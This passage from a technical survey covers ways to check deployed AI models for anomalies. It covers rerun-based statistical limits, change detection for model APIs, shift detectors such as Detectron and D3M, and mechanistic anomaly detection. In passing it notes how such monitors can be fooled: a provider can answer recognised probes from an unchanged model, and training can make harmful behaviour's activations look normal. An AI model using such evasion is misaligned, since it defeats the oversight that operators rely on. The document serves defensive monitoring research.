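The comparison can also miss a change that all the reruns share. Suppose each rerun differs from the starting model in 200 links, of which 100 change in every run and 100 change only in that run. Any two reruns also differ from each other in 200 links, because each has 100 changes of its own. No rerun is outside the spread, even though half of each rerun's changes are common to all of them.

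Hardware affected the measure about as much as the training seed did. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the starting model's list on another type of graphics processor, the list changed by 0.037, although the weights were the same. Rebuilding it on the original type reproduced it exactly. They suspect that rounding differences reorder links near the cut-off at 10,000. Their first analysis mixed processor types, and the number of DPO models outside the spread rose from none to two to all four as training got longer. When they built every list on one type of processor, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim that longer training had a larger effect. A developer should therefore measure the reruns and the model in question on the same hardware.

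### The most that a few reruns can prove

Suppose four copies refuse 88%, 90%, 91% and 92% of dangerous requests, and a new model refuses 80%. If the new model is simply another copy, the five scores are *exchangeable*: swapping the labels on the models would not change the probability of any result. Each of the five is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new model will come last one time in five. With k reruns and no ties, the probability is

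p = 1/(k + 1).

Without further assumptions, falling below all the reruns cannot provide stronger evidence than this. The probability would still be 1/5 if the new model refused only 40% of requests, because the argument uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. A claim at the 5% level needs 19 reruns, and a claim at the 1% level needs 99. If an unusually high score would also count as an anomaly, the probability doubles and a claim at the 1% level needs 199 reruns.

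Chen and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to distances between models, where it is easier to overlook. Twenty reruns form 190 pairs, but these don't support a claim of 1/191 because pairs that share runs are not independent. Among k + 1 models, only one can lie further from all the others than the others lie from each other. If the models are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be that one, so the chance for any particular model is at most 1/(k + 1). The 20 SFT reruns therefore support a claim of 1/21. The four original reruns supported only 1/5, although the distance from the starting model was many standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. If the starting model is outside the spread when compared with one chosen rerun, but not with all of them, the limit is 1/k.

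Even these figures depend on treating the starting model as one more rerun. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true, because every rerun started from that model. The assumption is more natural when a developer compares a new copy with earlier ones.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Eight scores can be divided into two labelled groups of four in 70 ways, and one group lies entirely above the other in only two of them. If the scores are exchangeable, the probability that four copies of a new recipe all score below, or all above, four copies of the old one is therefore 2/70, or 1/35. The SFT and DPO models separated this way after 29 steps each. Such a result is evidence that the recipes differ, but it can't show whether a particular copy is unusual for its recipe.

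### What a bell curve adds, and what it risks

A developer who assumes that copies follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) can also use the distances between scores. The lower *prediction limit*, below which a new copy should rarely fall, is

mean − t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the k reruns. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and allows for the uncertainty in s, while the square root allows for the uncertainty in the mean. With five reruns and a false-alarm rate of 1%, t is 3.75, so the limit lies 3.75 × 1.095 = 4.1 standard deviations below the mean. If the true mean and standard deviation were known, it would lie only 2.33 below.

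| Reruns | Smallest p from order alone | 1% limit with a bell curve, in standard deviations | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 39 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 8.0 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 4.1 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 3.0 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 1/21 | 2.6 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 2.4 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

If five copies refuse 89% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the monitor should flag a new copy only if it refuses less than about 77%. A developer who instead set the limit 2.33 standard deviations below the average, at 82%, would flag about 5% of ordinary copies rather than the intended 1%.

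Five reruns are too few to show whether the bell curve describes the scores well, especially the rare low ones that determine a 1% limit. For example, a developer who had trained only the two Greek models that scored 76.2% and 76.4% would calculate a 1% limit of about 71%, and would wrongly flag the third copy, which scored 68.7% but came from the same recipe. Including all three copies lowers the limit to about 38%, which is too low to catch most faults. Three runs are also too few to establish how common such poor runs are, because one in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

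Poor runs may also form a separate group, like the two Pythia outliers. In that case, it is better to look for a cause and record how often it occurs.

Noise from testing can make the estimated spread too large. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that the scores of unchanged models on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across sampling seeds. Testing a few copies once each on such a benchmark would mainly measure the test's own noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten test runs. These take far less compute than ten training runs, but repeated tests of one copy don't show how much copies differ.

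### Late checkpoints of a single run

Developers save versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Testing the last few takes much less compute than training new copies, and their scores also fluctuate. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this fluctuation can be used to estimate the spread across reruns. Ten of their models differed in starting weights and ten in data order. For each benchmark, they compared the standard deviation over a run's last checkpoints with the standard deviation across runs, both divided by the average score.

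Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs. Across benchmarks, R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, was 0.82 for runs with different starting weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders. This is good evidence that checkpoints can identify the noisier benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large. R² would be just as high if runs always differed three times as much as checkpoints, so a developer can't put the checkpoint figure directly into the formula for a prediction limit.

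Heineman and colleagues also averaged the last 20 checkpoints of each run before comparing runs, which removed much of the short-term fluctuation. A developer who releases a single checkpoint has to allow for variation both between runs and between checkpoints. If the two are independent, their variances add, so standard deviations of 3 and 2 points combine to give √(9 + 4), or about 3.6 points.

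Variation between checkpoints can also overstate the variation between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that an extra training phase improved a model with 3 billion parameters by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three different seeds, while the standard deviation between checkpoints was 0.5 points.

Using more checkpoints improves the estimate of fluctuation within a run. For most benchmarks, a random 20 of the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same standard deviation as all 30, although the overlap between the two sets makes close agreement more likely. But more checkpoints can't reveal a solution that the run never found. If one copy learned to refuse dangerous requests only in English, its late checkpoints would probably all share that weakness. The experiment's benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics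 and programming, so the link between checkpoint noise and seed noise remains untested for refusals and other safety behaviour.

### Repeating only part of the training

Many developers can repeat the last stage of training, because fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. The spread among these repeated runs is the right one for judging another fine-tune of the same pretrained model. It will usually be too narrow if the new model also comes from a new pretraining run.

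In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance in overall refusal rates, and the safety training seed accounted for 19%. A developer who repeated only the safety training would capture 19 of those 51 percentage points, and would have to multiply the measured standard deviation by √(51/19), or about 1.6, to cover both stages. The shares are uncertain, so this factor is only an illustration.

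Within one stage of training, varying a single source of randomness may produce most of the spread between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the variances from the two sources had added, the first figure would have been about 0.0105. This fits the earlier evidence that almost any small difference between runs can grow, although five runs are too few to tell the three figures apart.

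The original four DPO reruns all used the same data order, so they may have understated training variation. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the data separately for each of four new runs, the standard deviation of the distances between reruns rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and the number of models outside the spread after 29 steps fell from one to none. With only four runs in each set, chance could explain the change. Still, varying everything that would vary in a real rerun is safer and often requires no extra resources.

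### Smaller models and borrowed spreads

A developer can repeat the full recipe on a smaller model. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimates the noise in individual benchmark questions from eight Pythia copies with 410 million parameters. Small models can reveal which measures are unstable, but their spread may not match a large model's, since size had no simple effect in the Pythia experiments. Some behaviour also doesn't occur in small models. For example, developers can't measure how often copies learn to cheat on programming tests if the model can't write working programs. Repeating the recipe at several sizes would at least show whether the spread grows or shrinks with size, though extending that trend to a much larger model would still be a guess.

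Borrowing the spread of another recipe takes the least compute, and it can work when the difference being tested is very large. The SFT models, for example, would have been far outside the GRPO spread as well as their own. Borrowing is riskier when the difference is small or the training methods are less alike. The SFT reruns in the table trained only LoRA adapters. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights with the same data, learning rate and number of steps, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, about three times as far. A developer who borrowed the LoRA spread would have treated every pair of these ordinary copies as abnormally different. In the SFT experiment on Llama, the reruns were only 0.022 to 0.026 apart, so the spread from Qwen would have been too wide and could have hidden a real difference.

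For this reason, Chen and colleagues declined to apply their DPO spread to Tulu 3, a public series of models with only one DPO version. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also calls its 7.7-point range an assumption when applied to other model families. A developer who has to borrow a spread can use the widest one from several similar recipes, which causes fewer false alarms but misses more real differences. The developer can check the borrowed spread by training even one extra copy, and should not use that spread if the two copies are much further apart than it allows.

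## Telling a changed model from changed inputs after release

After release, the weights should stay the same, so variation between training runs no longer matters. If the model's behaviour shifts, the inputs, the weights or the serving conditions have changed. Fixed probes help to distinguish changed inputs from the other two causes because they hold the inputs constant.

### Comparing probes with live traffic

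Suppose the chat assistant's staff also send the model the same 2,000 test requests every week. If the refusal rate on these requests falls and stays down, the weights or the serving conditions must have changed, because the requests haven't. If the test rate holds steady while the rate in live traffic falls, the users' requests have probably changed.

| | Live behaviour steady | Live behaviour shifted |
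|---|---|---|
| Probe answers steady | No sign of a change | The inputs have probably changed |
| Probe answers shifted | The model or its serving conditions have changed, with little visible effect on users | The model or its serving conditions have changed, and the inputs may have changed too |

The top right cell needs the most care, because a model change that affects only inputs unlike the probes looks the same as a change in the inputs. For example, a single-message probe could not have triggered the fault in Anthropic's coding assistant that affected only idle sessions. A probe sent straight to the model would also miss a new standing instruction that the company's application adds to every prompt. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a similar limit when comparing two models, where prompts from general conversations reveal general differences but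 may miss those in a specialised field.

Probes can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If an operator had sent one probe an hour while Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, there would have been only an 18% chance that at least one of a day's 24 probes reached a faulty server. Even if one had, a single odd answer would not have looked like a lasting shift.

Replaying real requests improves the coverage. If privacy rules allow it, the staff can save a sample of last month's requests and send them to today's model. The total change then splits into two parts:

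total change = (today's model on old requests − old model on old requests) + (today's model on new requests − today's model on old requests).

Suppose the model refused 92% of the old requests last month, refuses 90% of them today, and refuses 86% of the new ones. Then two points of the fall come from the model or its serving conditions and four from the inputs. (If the old model is still available, running it on the new requests may give a different split, because the model change may matter more for some requests than for others.)

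### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Outside customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface for sending requests from a program, and can't inspect the weights. To check whether the model has changed, they can only collect answers at two times and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample test.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with about the smallest probe possible. They send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These log probabilities reveal far more than the token itself, but they fluctuate from request to request because of the rounding and batching effects described earlier. The test therefore compares averages. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the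 average log probabilities of token i in the two samples, and n is the number of different tokens that appear in either, the statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

When a token is missing from one reply's list, the test assigns it the lowest value on that list.

To decide whether S is unusually large, the test pools the replies, shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates S many times. Suppose a token's log probability was −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 in three old replies and −1.3, −1.4 and −1.5 in three new ones. The averages differ by 0.4. There are 20 ways to split the six values into an "old" group and a "new" group of three each, and only two of them give a difference that large, so the probability of getting one by chance is 1/10. With ten replies in each group there are 184,756 ways, so the test tries a random selection of them.

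Shuffling accounts for ordinary server noise as long as both samples contain the same kind of noise. If the server was much busier during the second sample, the test could flag a change to the model when only the load had changed.

Chauvin and colleagues checked the method on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They mixed the probes with real users' prompts to imitate a busy server. They compared each unaltered model 1,000 times with itself and 1,000 times with each of its altered versions. Comparing a model with itself shows how large S gets without any change.

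They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher score than a comparison between two samples from the unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Log-probability tracking averaged 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares the text of longer answers. The 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra test is cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling costs $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking, which uses a single token, and $332 for the algebra test.

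The smallest detectable change depends on the type of change. At an AUC of 0.9, the method could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single conversation, or the deletion of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions reached the same AUC only when one weight in 16 was deleted. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, because one step moved the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did. Real LoRA training may be easier to detect, since it often uses much larger steps than this experiment did.

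The researchers sampled 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) every hour for over four months. They compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. An S of 1.0 means the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the rule would probably miss changes as small as the smallest ones in the laboratory.

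The number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown. The researchers contacted four companies. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. In one flagged case, the tokens had changed but the probabilities had not, which suggests a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. A company could also defeat the method by recognising the probe and answering it from an unchanged model. The method may miss a change that only makes long answers end sooner, because the first token can stay the same.

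### Prompts on the border between two answers

Many services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. These prompts are useful as probes because a tiny change to the weights can change which token is most likely, although rounding can do the same.

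If the first token's score exceeds the second's by d, its probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). Suppose a change to the model raises d by 0.04:

| Prompt | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied tokens (d rises from 0 to 0.04) | 50% → 51% | 50% → 98% |
| Clear favourite (d rises from 1 to 1.04) | 73% → 74% | 100% → 100% |

The paper's general result is a signal-to-noise ratio for detecting small changes. With two tokens, its square reduces to

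p(1 − p) × (change in d)² / T²,

where p is the first token's probability. At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero.

The tester first sends many very short prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record its usual mix of answers. At each later check, the tester sends five border inputs three times each.

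The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers, but with so few samples this would cause too many false alarms. If an unchanged model gives two answers equally often, three draws will all match 25% of the time. With five such prompts, at least one will have three matching draws 76% of the time. Ten draws per prompt would cut the 25% to 0.2%. The experiments instead used a graded score based on the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If the old shares were 50% each, a two-to-one split gives a distance of 0.17 and three identical answers give 0.5. The score is the average distance over the prompts.

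On nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year with hourly checks. The best other text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. When the change was a single fine-tuning step, the AUC was 0.87. If the scores of changed and unchanged models followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.87 would mean that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the change in only about half of checks.

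The researchers found at least one border input on 73% of 131 live endpoints using 1,000 prompts each, and on 78% with a longer search. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and looked for distances that stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints showed this pattern. A public changelog confirmed one of the changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Two others may relate to a second entry in the same changelog. The rest have no independent confirmation, so this trial does not give a false-alarm rate either.

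The search relies on the server's noise, because a perfectly repeatable server would answer every prompt the same way each time. An operator with batch-invariant software and no caching can simply repeat the same probe on the same hardware, since even a slight difference in the probabilities means something has changed.

### Comparing a service with a trusted model

Comparing a service with its own past can't show that it was running the right model to begin with. Border inputs reveal a departure from the baseline but don't establish which model produced the baseline (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the service with a trusted version of the model that the tester runs locally. The tester needs the model's weights, so an outsider can do this only for open models.

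The tester sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the service and 100 times to the trusted model. The trusted model then scores all the responses. For each token in a response, it ranks every possible next token by probability and takes the logarithm of the actual token's rank. The average over the response is low when the response consists of words the trusted model would expect. The service's response then gets a percentile,

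r = (trusted responses with a lower score + U × trusted responses with the same score) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

If the two models are the same, the service's response is just one more draw, and the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs a worse model, its responses may often be unusual by the trusted model's standards, and the percentiles will bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. With n percentiles in ascending order, it is

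ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

Four evenly spaced percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the lowest possible value, about 0.02. Percentiles of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, and a value at least that high would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were the same.

This test assumes that an unchanged model produces evenly spread percentiles, whereas the two methods above estimate the ordinary noise from the service. The assumption may fail if the service uses different hardware, so Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on another type of Nvidia processor. With an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raised an alarm in 5.8%, 6.0% and 9.4% of 500 trials. The first two rates could differ from 5% by chance, but the third is clearly too high.

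The test was less sensitive to small changes than the other two appear to be. Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the service's responses with those of a compressed model and averaged the detection rate over these shares. For 4-bit compression, the average was 39% to 64%, depending on the model. For 8-bit compression, it was 13% for one model and 5% for the other two, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%.

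Whether a test reports a change also depends on the statistic it uses. For a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, a test that compares responses character by character reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test did so in 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored it, the character-by-character test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

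| Test | Access needed | Smallest change reported | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | $0.14 a year | Unknown on live services |
| Border inputs | Text only | One step of ordinary fine-tuning (AUC 0.87) | $2.2 a year | Unknown on live services |
| Rank test | Text, plus a trusted model | 4-bit compression, some of the time | 100 requests and 10,000 local responses per test | 5.8% to 9.4% on other hardware, against an intended 5% |

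All three tests pool many answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that pooling is well suited to detecting a substituted model because it averages out the variation within each model. The same averaging could hide an intermittent fault in a service whose provider believes nothing has changed.

None of the three can distinguish new weights from new serving conditions. An operator who holds the weights can, by checking that the files are unaltered and then running the probes on a separate server with the old software and hardware. If the probes produce the old answers again, the serving conditions caused the change.

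### Training models to disagree about new inputs

When the probes are steady but the inputs have changed, the operator needs to know whether the model still works on the new inputs. Ordinary tests for input shift only show that the inputs differ. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) applied several such tests to aerial photographs from a new collection, on which one classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. The tests generally detected the shift more often as the number of photographs rose from 16 to 64. But a test that compares only the inputs could give the same result for a shift that left accuracy unchanged.

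Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced Detectron, a method for finding "harmful" shifts, meaning changes in the inputs that threaten a model's accuracy. Models that agree on familiar data can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, a problem called underspecification, and Detectron deliberately searches for such disagreement. If another model can learn to contradict the deployed one on new inputs while still doing well on familiar data, the training data give little reason to trust the deployed model's answers on those inputs.

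The algorithm needs the original labelled training data and a small batch of new inputs, which need no labels:

1. Train a second model to give correct answers on the training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new inputs. Stop early if its accuracy on other familiar data drops by more than 5%.
2. Remove the new inputs on which it succeeds in disagreeing, and train another model on the rest, up to five models in all.
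3. Record the share of new inputs on which any of the models disagreed.
4. Repeat the process 100 times with equally large batches of familiar inputs that the deployed model did not see in training.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs exceeds 95% of the shares for familiar ones.

Suppose five models disagree about 11 of 20 new patients, and only 5% of the familiar batches had disagreements about more than 6 of 20. The algorithm would raise an alarm. The calibration in step 4 is essential because flexible models can also learn to disagree about some familiar inputs.

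In the first step, training minimises

Σ (error on familiar examples) + λ × Σ (disagreement error on new inputs), with λ = 1/(number of new inputs + 1).

With 20 new inputs, λ is 1/21. Disagreeing on all 20 is then worth 20/21, slightly less than one correct answer on a familiar example, so accuracy on familiar data comes first. For C possible classes, the disagreement error is

−(1/(C − 1)) × Σ log(probability of class c),

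where the sum runs over every class except the deployed model's answer. It is lowest when the new model spreads its probability evenly over the other classes.

A variant compares the *entropy* of the predictions, which is high when the deployed model and its challengers together spread their probability over several answers. It was often more sensitive, but its score is harder to interpret than a share of disagreements.

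### D3M: sampling instead of retraining

Detectron needs new training for every batch of inputs and permanent access to the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on the machine that runs the model. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called D3M that needs neither.

When the deployed model is first trained, it gets a last layer that produces, for each input, a bell curve for each class's score instead of a single score. Together, the curves approximate a *posterior distribution*, which describes how uncertain the scores remain after training. The model averages over the curves to produce its official answer.

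To calibrate the monitor, the operator takes a batch of familiar inputs and draws many sets of scores from the curves. For each set, the operator picks a random class for every input according to the scores, then calculates how often these answers disagree with the official ones. The operator records the highest disagreement rate and repeats the process on many familiar batches to see how high it usually gets. After release, the monitor calculates the highest rate for each batch of new inputs in the same way and raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen percentile of the rates recorded for familiar batches. The random draws replace Detectron's extra models, so monitoring needs no training.

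The table shows how often each method detected three shifts known to lower accuracy, using batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The shifts were to a second collection of everyday pictures (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) and heart disease records from other health systems. The last column gives the best result of any older method for each batch size.

| Data | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M | Best older method |
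|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday pictures | 37%, 54%, 83% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 33%, 52%, 74% |
| Tissue slides | 97%, 100%, 96% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 42%, 62%, 89% |
| Heart disease records | 24%, 57%, 82% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 38%, 25%, 69% | 15%, 51%, 98% |

Detectron's advantage was largest for tissue slides in batches of ten. The comparison with D3M is less reliable because Nguyen and colleagues state a false-alarm rate of 10%, but their figures for Detectron match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. If D3M was tested at 10% and Detectron at 5%, the higher rate would give D3M an advantage.

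D3M's detection rate also varied considerably with the seed. On the heart disease records, the rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. A monitor that involves training varies from one training run to the next, so an operator who trains it once may get a poor one without knowing it.

These three tests measure whether the methods detect harmful shifts, but not whether they raise false alarms on harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested that with a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from each later half-year. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then applied it to data with more and more patients from other age groups. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift about as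 well as the best competing methods. This is the best evidence here that a monitor can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, but it comes from one medical dataset.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimising Detectron's training loss doesn't always maximise disagreement. Suppose, for example, that one kind of picture occurs in both the familiar and the new data, there are ten classes, and the new data carry three times as much weight as the familiar data. Contradicting the deployed model would maximise disagreement, but the loss is lowest when the new model gives 25% probability to the deployed model's answer and about 8% to each of the other nine. The deployed model's answer is still the most likely one, so the new model agrees with it. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw and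 report that it detects harmful shifts more often.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) extends the idea to large pretrained models for tables of data. Its monitor, CALD, briefly fine-tunes part of the model. CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods on harmful shifts in 14 datasets. It also raised alarms about some harmless shifts, and the paper argues that a monitor of this type can't completely avoid such false alarms.

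### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments on disagreement used a language model that writes free text. The calibration is the easiest part of the method to apply to such a model. Whatever the monitor measures on a batch of new inputs, it should also measure on many familiar batches of the same size. The rest of the method might work where a language model chooses from a few fixed labels, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for a comment. A developer could leave the model unchanged and train small classifiers on its internal activity to disagree with it, though this is also untested.

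Disagreement is harder to define for free text, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. The monitor would need a judge to decide whether answers agree, and the judge can make errors. Repeated sampling from a language model is also a poor substitute for D3M's posterior, because a model may phrase a correct answer in ten ways or give the same wrong answer ten times. Its token probabilities reflect variation in wording as well as any uncertainty about what is true.

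Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and Detectron's calibration alone can require 500 training runs (100 batches with up to five models each). Large models may also be too flexible for the test. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained their challengers for too long, the challengers disagreed on nearly all inputs, so disagreement no longer distinguished familiar inputs from new ones. A large language model might reach that point quickly.

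Detectron and D3M also assume that the right answer to each input stays the same. For an assistant, the right answer may change when the company revises its refusal policy or a tool starts returning different results. A rise in disagreement would not reliably reveal such changes, because the inputs may look the same as before.

An operator could instead run a second, independently trained model on a sample of live requests and track how often they disagree. This requires no new training, but it would miss any fault both models share, such as refusing dangerous requests only in English.

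## Judging single responses and agent runs against a trusted reference set

The tests in the previous section pool many answers, so they can't show whether a single response is unusual. An operator who wants to hold back one answer, or stop an agent mid-task, has to judge that case on its own. The usual method is to collect a reference set of cases known to be normal and measure how far each new case is from them.

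### Distance inside the model

A model can reach the same answer by working through the problem or by repeating the user's opinion, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell which. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2022, therefore examines the model's internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The operator records these for trusted inputs, estimates their distribution, and scores each new input by its distance from that distribution. The operator doesn't need examples of bad behaviour or a guess about what form it might take.

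A common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which allows for how much each activation normally varies and which ones normally rise and fall together. If x is the list of activations for a new input, μ is the average list for the trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix (a table of how the activations vary, singly and in pairs), the distance is

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

For only two activations, this is the same as

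D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²),

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which the two activations differ from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose the first activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the second averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8. One new response has activations of 7 and 14, and another has 7 and 6. Both responses are two standard deviations from the average on each activation. For the first, D² is (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4, so the distance is 2.1. For the second, D² is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40, so the distance is 6.3. The second response is much more unusual because the two activations normally rise together, but in this response one is above its average and the other is below.

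### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this method on models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names from Alice's group, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 from Bob's group. They treated prompts with names from Alice's group as normal and those with names from Bob's as anomalous.

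The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions and twelve other names from each group, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a familiar name. In an earlier version with one name per role, detectors often did much better, which suggests that they partly relied on recognising the name.

The researchers compared two settings. In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted set and must judge each new prompt separately. In the offline setting, it also has the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts and can look for unusual patterns among them. The online Mahalanobis detector distinguished Bob prompts from Alice prompts with an average AUC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The best offline method averaged 0.936 and 0.791. Offline detection suits a review of past responses, but it can't stop the first bad one.

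Results varied much more between tasks. The table gives the average AUC over the different detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

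The detectors failed on sentiment and city populations for Llama. The population task was also unbalanced, since the right answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and never for the hard ones in the test. Two other poor results came from tasks where Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so they are not failures of the detectors.

Switching to another detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours. Detectors based on the same activations will therefore tend to miss the same cases.

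The detectors responded to how the model worked, not just to wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, slightly more than 0.790 on questions where they would differ. This is what the method is meant to do, but it also means an alarm doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

An AUC also hides a practical problem with this reference set. It compares hard Bob questions with hard Alice questions, so it would stay high even if both scored far above the easy trusted questions. An operator who set a cut-off from the easy questions might then flag nearly every hard question, whether it named Alice or Bob. The trusted inputs should therefore be about as hard as the inputs the model receives in use.

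### Whether a response depends on the same parameters

Earlier researchers showed that training can also hide a harmful behaviour by making its activations resemble normal ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a response depends on the same parameters as trusted responses do, without using activations.

Their method makes many slightly altered versions of the model by changing its weights at random, while keeping them close to the originals. For each version, it records the *loss* on every trusted example, which is high when the model finds the example's answer improbable. It also records the loss on the new response, taking the original model's own output as the answer. If two responses depend on the same parameters, an alteration that makes one less probable should usually do the same to the other. The score is

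average over the trusted examples of correlation(loss on the trusted example, loss on the new response),

and a low score indicates an anomaly.

Suppose the losses on a trusted example in four altered versions are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. A new response with losses of 2.0, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.2 has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Another, with losses of 2.20, 2.00, 2.05 and 2.15, has a correlation of zero, although its average loss is the same. (In practice, the method uses many more versions and trusted examples.)

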